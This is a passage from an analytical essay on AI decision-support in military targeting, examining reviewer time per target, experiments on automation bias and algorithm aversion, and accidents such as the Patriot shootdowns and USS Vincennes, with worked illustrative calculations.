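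Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the question is how fast a military chooses to "run with scissors", or can risk not doing so, and that the current approach is to sprint, as Lyngaas reports.

### Where the speed and staffing figures come from

The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She wrote that a cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her later study with Mikolic-Torreira dates this result to 2022, while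 CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves labour, though probably less than the ratio of 100 to 1 suggests, because it may not count the same people on both sides. At least 21 software companies helped develop the system, and the cell also relied on people elsewhere who collected and maintained its data. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing at practice targets. Nobody lives on a firing range, so these tests could not measure how often the cell would mistake a home for a military building in a war. General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who commanded the corps and championed the project, judged its progress by targeting efficiency.

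Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If one 20-person cell made all of them, with one person working on each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The best-known figure from actual combat is the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Kurilla, who later headed US Central Command, has said that the command built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with room for more. American forces do not seem to have kept up that pace. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If his figure counts the same things and covers the start of the war, the rate fell to about 330 a day after the first day.

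In May, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks and compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Admiral Cooper, Kurilla's successor, has spoken of hours and sometimes days becoming seconds. These figures probably describe different steps. A search that once took days may now take seconds, but a person may take longer to decide.

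Stanley had reason to present the software favourably, because his office runs Maven and he was explaining to Congress how it might serve more than three million users. He said AI can sift large amounts of data faster and "often more accurately" than an analyst alone, but he gave no error rate. He also did not mention civilian casualties, although the Minab strike had happened less than eleven weeks earlier.

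Maven saves time partly by reducing the need to move data by hand. Stanley has said that staff previously worked in eight or nine separate systems and carried detections from one to the next. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and chances for error, and a single system removes many copying mistakes. But each transfer also put the file in front of another person, who might have noticed something odd. Johnson describes the general problem by drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that tightly coupled systems, in which one step quickly triggers the next, leave people less time to respond when something fails.

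### Reviewer minutes per target

The rate of strikes puts an upper limit on how much attention each target can get:

minutes per target = (reviewers on duty × minutes on duty × share of time spent reviewing) / targets.

The table applies this to 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It assumes that the reviewers do nothing else, that someone replaces them whenever they rest, and that their errors follow the invented curve from the stopping rule.

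| Reviewers on duty at all times | Minutes per target | Chance of error left | Wrongful strikes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 8.7% | 87 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 2.4% | 24 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.6% | 6 |

Keeping twenty reviewers on duty around the clock takes at least 40 people working twelve-hour shifts. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each have to look at every file, they have to split the 28.8 minutes for each file, which leaves 9.6 minutes per person. There may be far fewer people who can give final approval than there are analysts. A single commander who approved all 1,000 targets would have 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours.

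Staff had prepared many of the targets earlier, so these numbers are not an estimate of what happened in Iran. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets came from existing files and needed only five minutes each to confirm, while 200 were new. Twenty reviewers have 28,800 minutes in a day. Confirming the old files takes 4,000 minutes, which leaves 124 minutes for each new target. Under those assumptions, reviewers have time for a serious review even at the first day's pace.

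The mix of old and new targets matters a great deal, and public accounts of it differ. Kurilla's word "dynamically" suggests targets found during operations, whereas former officials told Semafor that the United States had compiled its list of fixed Iranian targets over decades. Earlier work on a target also helps only if it is still valid. Five minutes may be enough to confirm a bridge, which is recognizable from above, but confirming that nobody has turned a barracks into a school requires a fresh look at who uses it, however long analysts spent on the file ten years ago.

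### The September 2026 hearing in Congress

At a hearing on military AI and human rights on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of the US House of Representatives that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics at the hearing also worried that targeting could move faster than people can verify it, as the article's title indicates.

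An approval gives a person control only if she had a real chance to find a reason to refuse. A commander with 86 seconds can notice that the coordinates are in the wrong country, but she can't find out whether a family has moved into the building. She must either trust the people and software that handled the target earlier or refuse targets she has no specific reason to doubt. The record will contain a human approval for every strike, regardless of how much she could check.

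The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting software. The warning is persuasive about what approval requires, but people outside the military are poorly placed to say how many minutes American reviewers actually had.

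In June, Human Rights Watch, one of the organisations represented, had already called on states to keep the speed and scale of military systems within the cognitive capacities of their users (*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). To apply this limit, a force would have to know how long its reviewers need to find most of the mistakes in a file, and then cap the number of files per shift. It could raise the cap if better tools made checking faster, but not because it was producing targets faster.

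### When faster analysis leaves more time for checking

Supporters of the software can reply that slow work is often careless too, because staff spend their time on clerical tasks. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Some drone footage went unwatched. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a day's worth of the company's images. Without software to sort them, people would never look at most of those images.

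Cukor's figures allow an estimate of how the time saved could affect errors. Suppose an analyst has 100 minutes and spends 97 of them collecting data on one target and 3 checking it. On the curve used earlier, this leaves a 7.4% chance of error. If software cuts collection to 10 minutes per target, she can handle three targets in the same 100 minutes and check each for about 23 minutes, which reduces the chance of error to about 1% per target. The expected number of mistakes falls from 0.07 to 0.03, even though she covers three times as many targets.

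But her commander may instead keep the checks at 3 minutes and ask for as many targets as possible. She then checks nearly eight, still with an error rate of 7.4%, and the expected number of mistakes rises to 0.57. Since the software is the same in both cases, the reply holds only if commanders limit the number of targets and assign the saved time to checking.

Armed forces appear to expect to use the time saved for more strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster targeting will make artillery units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too, which would happen only if the units fired more. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon also cut several of its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, according to the Los Angeles Times. To use the time for human review instead, armed forces would need to keep their specialist reviewers as they add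 software.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because its interface lets users validate the labels that AI puts on images. An easy way to check labels saves time, but CSIS does not report how often users check them or how many mistakes they catch. More automation can also create more work for people. Lyngaas, reporting a talk by Kurilla, writes that the growth in data created a need for more people to review and approve all the potential targets.

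The supporters' case is stronger when the software speeds up the checking itself. If a tool puts the newest photograph, the map and the old analyst's note side by side, the officer may find mistakes twice as fast. Suppose the chance of error falls as 0.10 × e^(−t/5), where t is minutes of checking, and each minute of delay again counts as a loss of 1 unit. She should then stop after 15 minutes instead of 23, with a 0.5% chance of error remaining instead of 1%. These gains come before anyone decides how to use the saved minutes.

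Speed can also keep information fresh. Suppose the chance that civilians move into a building is 2% a day. A plan that relies on a check made 72 hours before the strike has about a 6% chance of missing new residents, compared with 1% for a check made 12 hours before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see AI as an opportunity to revisit the 72-hour schedule for planned air strikes. A shorter schedule would reduce this risk only if staff made their last check close to the strike, rather than just processing the same old records faster.

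### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

People can also make fatal mistakes under pressure when no AI has recommended the target. On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired on a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and well over 100 Afghans, and commanders expected another attack. They mistook the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a militant preparing one. The Los Angeles Times describes the cause as misidentification. Public accounts describe people interpreting drone video and intelligence reports, and do not mention an AI recommendation.

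The crew and analysts had followed the car for about eight hours, far longer than the 23 minutes in the example. The pressure came from the belief that the car might soon reach the airport, which made further delay look extremely dangerous. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. He also found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch.

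Once the observers suspected Ahmadi, ordinary stops and the loading of containers looked like preparations for an attack. More footage gave them more to interpret in the same way, so the hours of watching did not reduce the chance of error as the stopping rule assumes. An image classifier that marked the child might have helped in the last two minutes, if someone with the authority to stop the launch had seen the mark. A program that scored the car's route as suspicious could just as easily have made the observers more certain.

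After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's capacity to prevent civilian harm, including the teams that Hegseth cut before the war with Iran.

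## Automation bias and algorithm aversion: experiments and accidents

The observers in Kabul misjudged a driver without any advice from a machine. An officer with an AI-DSS has to judge the software's advice as well as the target, usually without time to repeat its analysis. She may show automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, or algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice although it is more reliable than the alternative. Both definitions depend on the machine's accuracy, so an officer who agrees with the software 95% of the time may be biased or may just have good software.

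### When following the machine makes sense

Suppose an officer and a program each have to decide whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Let h be the probability that her answer is right and a the probability that the program's answer is right, and suppose their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the program is right is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)],

which is above 50% whenever a is greater than h. If she is 75% sure and the program is right 90% of the time, the program wins 75% of such disagreements, and she should change her answer. If she is 95% sure, perhaps because she watched the vehicle unload bricks, the program is right only 32% of the time, and she should keep it.

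Changing her answer doesn't mean she should fire. A 75% probability that the vehicle is a launcher is still far below the 95% threshold that applies if a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target.

Someone with little time can sensibly follow a program that is usually right. Under the stopping rule in the previous section, an officer who loses 1 unit for each minute of delay stops checking once the chance of error is down to 1%, so she shouldn't check the output of a system that is already right 99% of the time.

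The shortcut becomes a bias when she has reason to think a case is unusual but treats it like the others. Suppose a program is wrong about 10 of 1,000 targets, and 8 of those errors are among the 40 targets with records more than ten years old. The program is right 99% of the time overall but wrong 20% of the time on old records. An officer who can see that a record is old should check it for 30 minutes under the same rule. If she approves the target at once because the system is "99% accurate", she is relying on the system too much.

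### Errors of commission and omission

Research on this problem began in aviation. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described how people use automated aids as a "heuristic replacement" for actively looking for information. Skitka and colleagues later concluded that automated cues make people less likely to seek other evidence or think carefully about the evidence they have. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, quotes that conclusion and adds that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews became complacent.

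Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as accepting the label "tank" on a picture of a bus, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. If staff at US Central Command did expect Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike, they made an error of omission.

Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. A commentary in War on the Rocks distinguishes both errors from a problem that arises earlier. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. But if the software has already dropped the better options, she can choose badly even if she weighs the remaining ones perfectly. In Simon's terms, the fault is then in the set of available actions, A, and doubting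 the recommendation will not restore the missing options.

### Why a reliable aid can hide its errors

According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who finds a mistake in every tenth file is regularly reminded to check. If she finds one in every hundred, she may work for days without seeing any, and most of her checking will seem wasted.

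A more accurate aid can leave a team no better off if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a program makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 8 get through. An improved version makes only 10 errors, but the reviewers have become used to agreeing with it and catch 10%, so 9 get through. In this invented example, the improved version still lets fewer errors through than the original as long as reviewers catch more than 20% of them. The danger is greatest when a force counts on its reviewers to catch the same share of errors as before.

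Such trust can form quickly. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

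Some of the radiologists' trust in the suggestions was reasonable. The first ten were all correct, and after such a run Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rough estimate, puts the chance that the next one is correct at 11 in 12, or 92%. The radiologists had no way to know that these ten were a misleading sample. But they could see the images, and even the most experienced of them missed more than half of the cases in which an image contradicted the suggestion. An army that introduces a targeting system with a series of successful demonstrations could create the same kind of misplaced trust.

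### The aircraft-identification experiment

Most early experiments on automation bias used small American samples and civilian tasks. In a 2022 survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In China and Russia, the samples included only city dwellers.

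Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The pictures in the first five real rounds hid part of the aircraft but left enough visible to tell whose it was, while those in the last five completely hid one of the three features.

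After each first answer, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change their answer or keep it. The researchers varied three things at random:

- the team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained;
- its recommendation was either right or wrong.

In about one round in nine, participants got no recommendation and could not change their answer.

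People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted the first answer about half the time. If people seldom abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they must have switched in nearly half of all disagreements. They switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. The description of the AI's testing raised the overall switching rate by less than two percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

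Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people's likelihood of changing their answers after advice from the AI first rose and then fell with their background in AI. They measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and those with the most background rely on it about as much as they should.

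The shape of the curve is easier to accept than that interpretation, because a switch can correct a mistake as well as create one, so the switching rate alone cannot show who relied on the AI too much. There were also few people at the expert end, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. An appendix gives more direct evidence, but only for people who had done poorly during practice. Among them, the share of switches that were to the correct answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

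Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after advice from the AI, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Comparing a with h justifies this difference, because people who are less likely to be right have more reason to take advice.

### The repetition at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, most of whom will become Army officers. They invited 529 cadets taking a required international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

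The researchers concentrated on the easier rounds with AI advice because participants could check the answer against the picture only in those rounds. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, that both groups are equally averse to algorithms, and that aversion is far more common than bias in both.

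#### What the percentages count

A second analysis in the same paper found automation bias rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, about twice the first pair of figures, mainly because the two analyses use different denominators. The table shows the published counts, with shares recalculated on the assumption that half of the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
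| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Share estimated by the statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer after correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of trials with correct advice | about 89% | about 90% |

The lower pair of bias figures counts every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The statistical model used only the 870 trials with wrong advice and complete participant data, so its figures better measure how often wrong advice misleads people. Cadets do about twice as well as the public on either measure.

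The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their table seems to include trials in which the AI agreed. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and 44% of those rounds included AI advice. That would produce about 520 trials with advice, whether the AI agreed or not, and the table has 516.

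If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. With only two possible answers, a person can reject correct advice only if her first answer was wrong. For all 229 cases to be real rejections, cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 229 of about 258 trials, yet they were right 77% of the time in practice rounds. The published counts therefore can't show that aversion was more common than bias, or that cadets were as averse as the public.

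The paper also reports overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in its tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text. In both cases, the cadets' rate is a little over half the public's.

#### Whether the cadets were better calibrated

The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, which is barely above guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing should take advice from any aid they think is better than a coin toss, while someone who is right 77% of the time should be much harder to persuade. This difference in skill could explain why the public followed more wrong advice, even if both groups had the same attitudes to AI.

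Kahn and colleagues tried to rule this out by including practice scores in their model, along with age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. The gap between the groups remained, which supports their view, but five practice rounds measure skill poorly. About a third of people whose true accuracy is 77% will get three or fewer right, and about a fifth of people whose true accuracy is 52% will get four or five right. Adjusting for practice scores therefore removes only part of the difference in skill.

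The two groups also differed in ways that matching by age and education could not remove. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The researchers reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technical knowledge and that the average person still knew little about AI. But people of that age may have changed their attitudes to AI regardless of military training. The comparison group came from nine countries, and 57% of its members were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

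The best sign of good calibration is that the cadets paid attention to evidence of the adviser's reliability, as officers should. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The matched public switched about equally often in every condition.

In this experiment, though, the evidence was false. Well-tested advisers were right no more often than the others. For anyone who could do better than chance, the best policy was to ignore all advice, even in the trials where the AI happened to be right. Participants couldn't know this, so it would be unfair to call their switching irrational, but it also means the experiment has no correct level of trust to compare them with.

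Kahn and colleagues note two further limits. They could measure only errors of commission, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. The cadets may therefore be as likely as anyone else to miss something a system fails to flag. Also, a person who keeps her answer may be confident in it without distrusting the machine.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

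*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested people closer to real targeting. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI-DSS used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion.

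One of the researchers described what appears to be the same work in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researcher reported no evidence of automation bias but warned that this is a single study with clear limitations.

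A lower approval rate is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the machine's information was at least as reliable as the human officer's. A soldier may reasonably think that an intelligence officer knows things that are not in the file, which would also explain why more detail closed the gap.

The stronger effect at high collateral damage may not reflect growing distrust either. Suppose a soldier is 92% sure a target is genuine if an officer identified it and 88% sure if the machine did. If she requires 80% certainty when few bystanders are at risk, she approves both targets. If she requires 90% when many are at risk, she approves only the officer's. She trusts the machine equally in both cases, but the four-point gap changes her decision only when many bystanders are at risk.

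These results are hard to reconcile with the 20-second checks that one officer described for Lavender, but both may be accurate, because people in an experiment don't have a queue of targets or a commander demanding more. The Israeli experiments are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine, but much weaker evidence of what the same soldiers do weeks into a war.

### Simulated drone strikes with random advice

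Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the opposite tendency in civilians. In their first experiment, 135 people from a university sample played a drone operator, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as containing enemies or civilians.

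After participants gave their first answer, a humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with them. It had told them it could make mistakes. It agreed in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision on whether to kill in 61.9%. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time. Reversing the same number of answers at random would have left only about 46% correct, so participants did use some judgement.

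The second experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* moved the task online, with a more varied group of 423 participants. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell because most of their first answers were right, so most of the robot's objections were wrong. The robot's human appearance made little difference, since participants still reversed 65.1% of their identifications when the machine had no face and disagreed only through a text box.

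Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but twelve trials were probably too few to support that inference. If a participant is right 72% of the time and a good robot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they will disagree in about a third of trials. They would then disagree at least six times in twelve trials about 16% of the time by chance, so six disagreements were only weak evidence that the robot was faulty. Participants also were not told after each trial who had been right.

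The participants had no good reason to trust the robot. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated its ability at the task 3.78 on average and their own 2.85, after only an introduction and some confident opinions. In the first experiment, people who changed their answers had averaged 49% confidence before the robot spoke, compared with 66% among those who kept theirs. Changing the answer was reasonable given those beliefs, but the beliefs themselves were mistaken. A targeting officer who never learns which strikes were wrong could hold such a belief for years.

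In both experiments, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. That fits the Israeli finding of greater caution when more bystanders are at risk. The large difference in overall reliance may come mostly from the tasks. Holbrook's participants relied on a faint memory of an image they could no longer check, whereas participants in the aircraft experiment could compare the picture's visible features with a guide. People seem to rely on a machine most when they have little evidence of their own, which is also when they are least able to catch its errors.

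Fatigue may make this worse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied people looking for undersea threats with software that marked possible targets. Participants relied on the software to a reasonable degree, and fatigue did not change how much they used it, but tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. An officer who approves a wrong target at the end of a long shift may feel surer about it than she would have in the morning, so her confidence is a poor guide to which files to check again.

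### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Patriot's software has to distinguish friendly aircraft from ballistic and radar-homing missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to failures in its automated tracking and "identification friend or foe" systems. Each accident began with an error in the automated aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings allowed the error to persist.

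The crews had a strong reason to follow the system, since waiting to check a track could get them killed if it really was an incoming missile. But friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq. When the base rate of missiles is that low, many alarms can be false even if the system rarely misidentifies an aircraft, and a crew that knows only the system's overall accuracy will trust an alarm too much.

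This is an error of commission, but it is unclear how much of it came from the crews' own bias. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with the commanders who wrote them. A crew that left Patriot on its usual settings was doing what its organisation expected. The crew members might have shown no unusual attitudes to automation if they had been tested as the cadets were in the West Point experiment.

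### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. They cite the case as an example of how harmful algorithm aversion can be.

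That description probably oversimplifies the machine's part. According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Correct readings of height and code did not by themselves identify the aircraft as an airliner. Someone had to read them, pass them on and work out what they implied, and an error at any of those steps looks the same afterwards as a refusal to believe the machine.

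The crew clearly acted against correct data from their own system, but it is much less certain that they distrusted the system. Like the observers in Kabul, they expected an attack, and they may have misread a number or accepted a colleague's mistaken report without weighing the system's reliability against their own.

Telling crews to trust their systems more would have made the Vincennes disaster less likely but the Patriot shootdowns more likely. Neither case shows which bias is more common, because investigators seldom examine crews who rightly follow or overrule a system.

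Both errors were false positives. The Patriot crews accepted a machine's incorrect evidence that an aircraft was hostile, while the Vincennes crew disregarded correct evidence that an aircraft was not hostile. Scepticism towards software therefore protects civilians only when the software recommends a strike, and it can lead to their deaths when the software's output is evidence that a target is civilian.

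## Arranging people and machines so that errors are caught

An officer who trusts her software too much does less damage if someone else catches the mistake. Armed forces therefore have an analyst review the software's label, a lawyer read the file and a commander approve the strike. These checks help only if the people making them are right about the targets that the software gets wrong.

In an invented example, a program examines 100 civilian sites and wrongly nominates 10 of them as military targets, and the force strikes only the nominations that a reviewer accepts. If she works from her own evidence and misses 20% of the errors, 2 civilian sites stay on the list. If she has already seen the program's label and misses 60%, 6 stay on the list. If she reads the same outdated record that caused the program's errors, all 10 may stay.

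A test of the reviewer's overall accuracy might not reveal the difference. In each hypothetical situation in the table, she judges all 100 sites and gets 20 wrong.

| What the reviewer works from | Wrong on the machine's 10 errors | Wrong on the other 90 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Her own evidence | 2 | 18 |
| The machine's label as well | 6 | 14 |
| The same stale record | 10 | 10 |

She is right 80% of the time in every row. But her mistakes lead to strikes on civilian sites only among the 10 that the program wrongly nominated, because it never nominated the other 90.

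### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Let a be the share of civilian sites that the program gets wrong and b the share that the reviewer gets wrong. Let φ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both go wrong on exactly the same sites. The share that both get wrong is

ab + φ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the product ab is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. A correlation of zero leaves 2 civilian sites in 100 on the list. A correlation of only one third triples that to 6, and two thirds raises it to 10.

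Adding reviewers does little to catch errors they all share. Suppose 3 of the 10 wrong nominations come from a stale record that every reviewer reads, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the other 7. One reviewer leaves 4.4 errors on average, two leave 3.3 and three leave 3.1. No number of reviewers can bring the total below 3. If a new photograph made the 3 shared errors as easy to spot as the rest, a single reviewer would leave only 2 errors on average.

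Extra checks also screen out some real targets. Suppose the program also examines 100 military sites and correctly nominates 90. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of those, 72 remain, so the force misses 28 military sites instead of 10.

### When a team beats its better member

Researchers distinguish two standards for a human-machine team. A team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and complementarity, or synergy, if it does better than either member alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team can also reach an answer that neither member proposed. For example, if an analyst identifies a building as a barracks and a program classifies it as a warehouse, comparing their evidence might lead the team to conclude that it is a school.

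Complementarity requires the members to err on different cases and someone to know which one to believe when they disagree. Suppose a program is right about 90% of sites and an analyst about 80%, with independent errors. Both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 2% of the time. They disagree about the remaining 26%, and the program is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. An officer who always picked the right side would be right 98% of the time. If she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, she would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analyst but worse than the program. To beat the program, she has to pick the right side in more than 69% of disagreements.

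If the analyst is wrong about every site the program gets wrong, the team cannot exceed 90% accuracy, even if it always judges correctly which of the two to believe.

### What experiments on combined performance have found

Most real teams resemble the coin toss. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Both analyses express differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 would put the average team above about 74% of people working alone.

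| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 from 106 experiments | 1,955 from 420 papers |
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with its better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2024 results depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in those results, teams beat their better member by 0.46 when that was the person and fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting a machine's mistakes. In the 2026 data, people gained the most over working alone when the AI was the stronger member. Both findings can be true because a weak analyst can improve a great deal with a strong program and still do worse than the program would alone.

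The 2026 figure of −0.35 rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also measured the AI alone. A little of the shortfall may be statistical, since whichever of the human or the AI scored higher in an experiment tends to have also been lucky. AI agents did nearly all the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the main result agrees with the 2024 study, which people compiled by hand, so the agents' mistakes are unlikely to have produced it.

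It is much less clear what these averages imply for a targeting cell. Differences between the experiments, rather than chance, account for more than 90% of the variation in results, and the 2026 study pools gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. Some teams do achieve synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who used a language model to help decide how much stock to order scored about 10% higher than the better of the two working alone. All three arrangements also included a standard ordering algorithm. Stock managers, however, get quick feedback on their mistakes, which targeting officers often lack.

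A force may also have good reason to keep the reviewer when the program alone is more accurate, because the reviewer can reduce harm to civilians. In the example with 100 civilian and 100 military sites, the program alone makes 10 wrongful nominations and misses 10 targets, so it is 90% accurate. Adding the independent reviewer cuts wrongful nominations to 2 but raises missed targets to 28, and accuracy falls to 85%. If a missed target counts as one unit of loss and a wrongful strike as 20, the total loss still falls from 210 units to 68.

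### Keeping the second judgement independent

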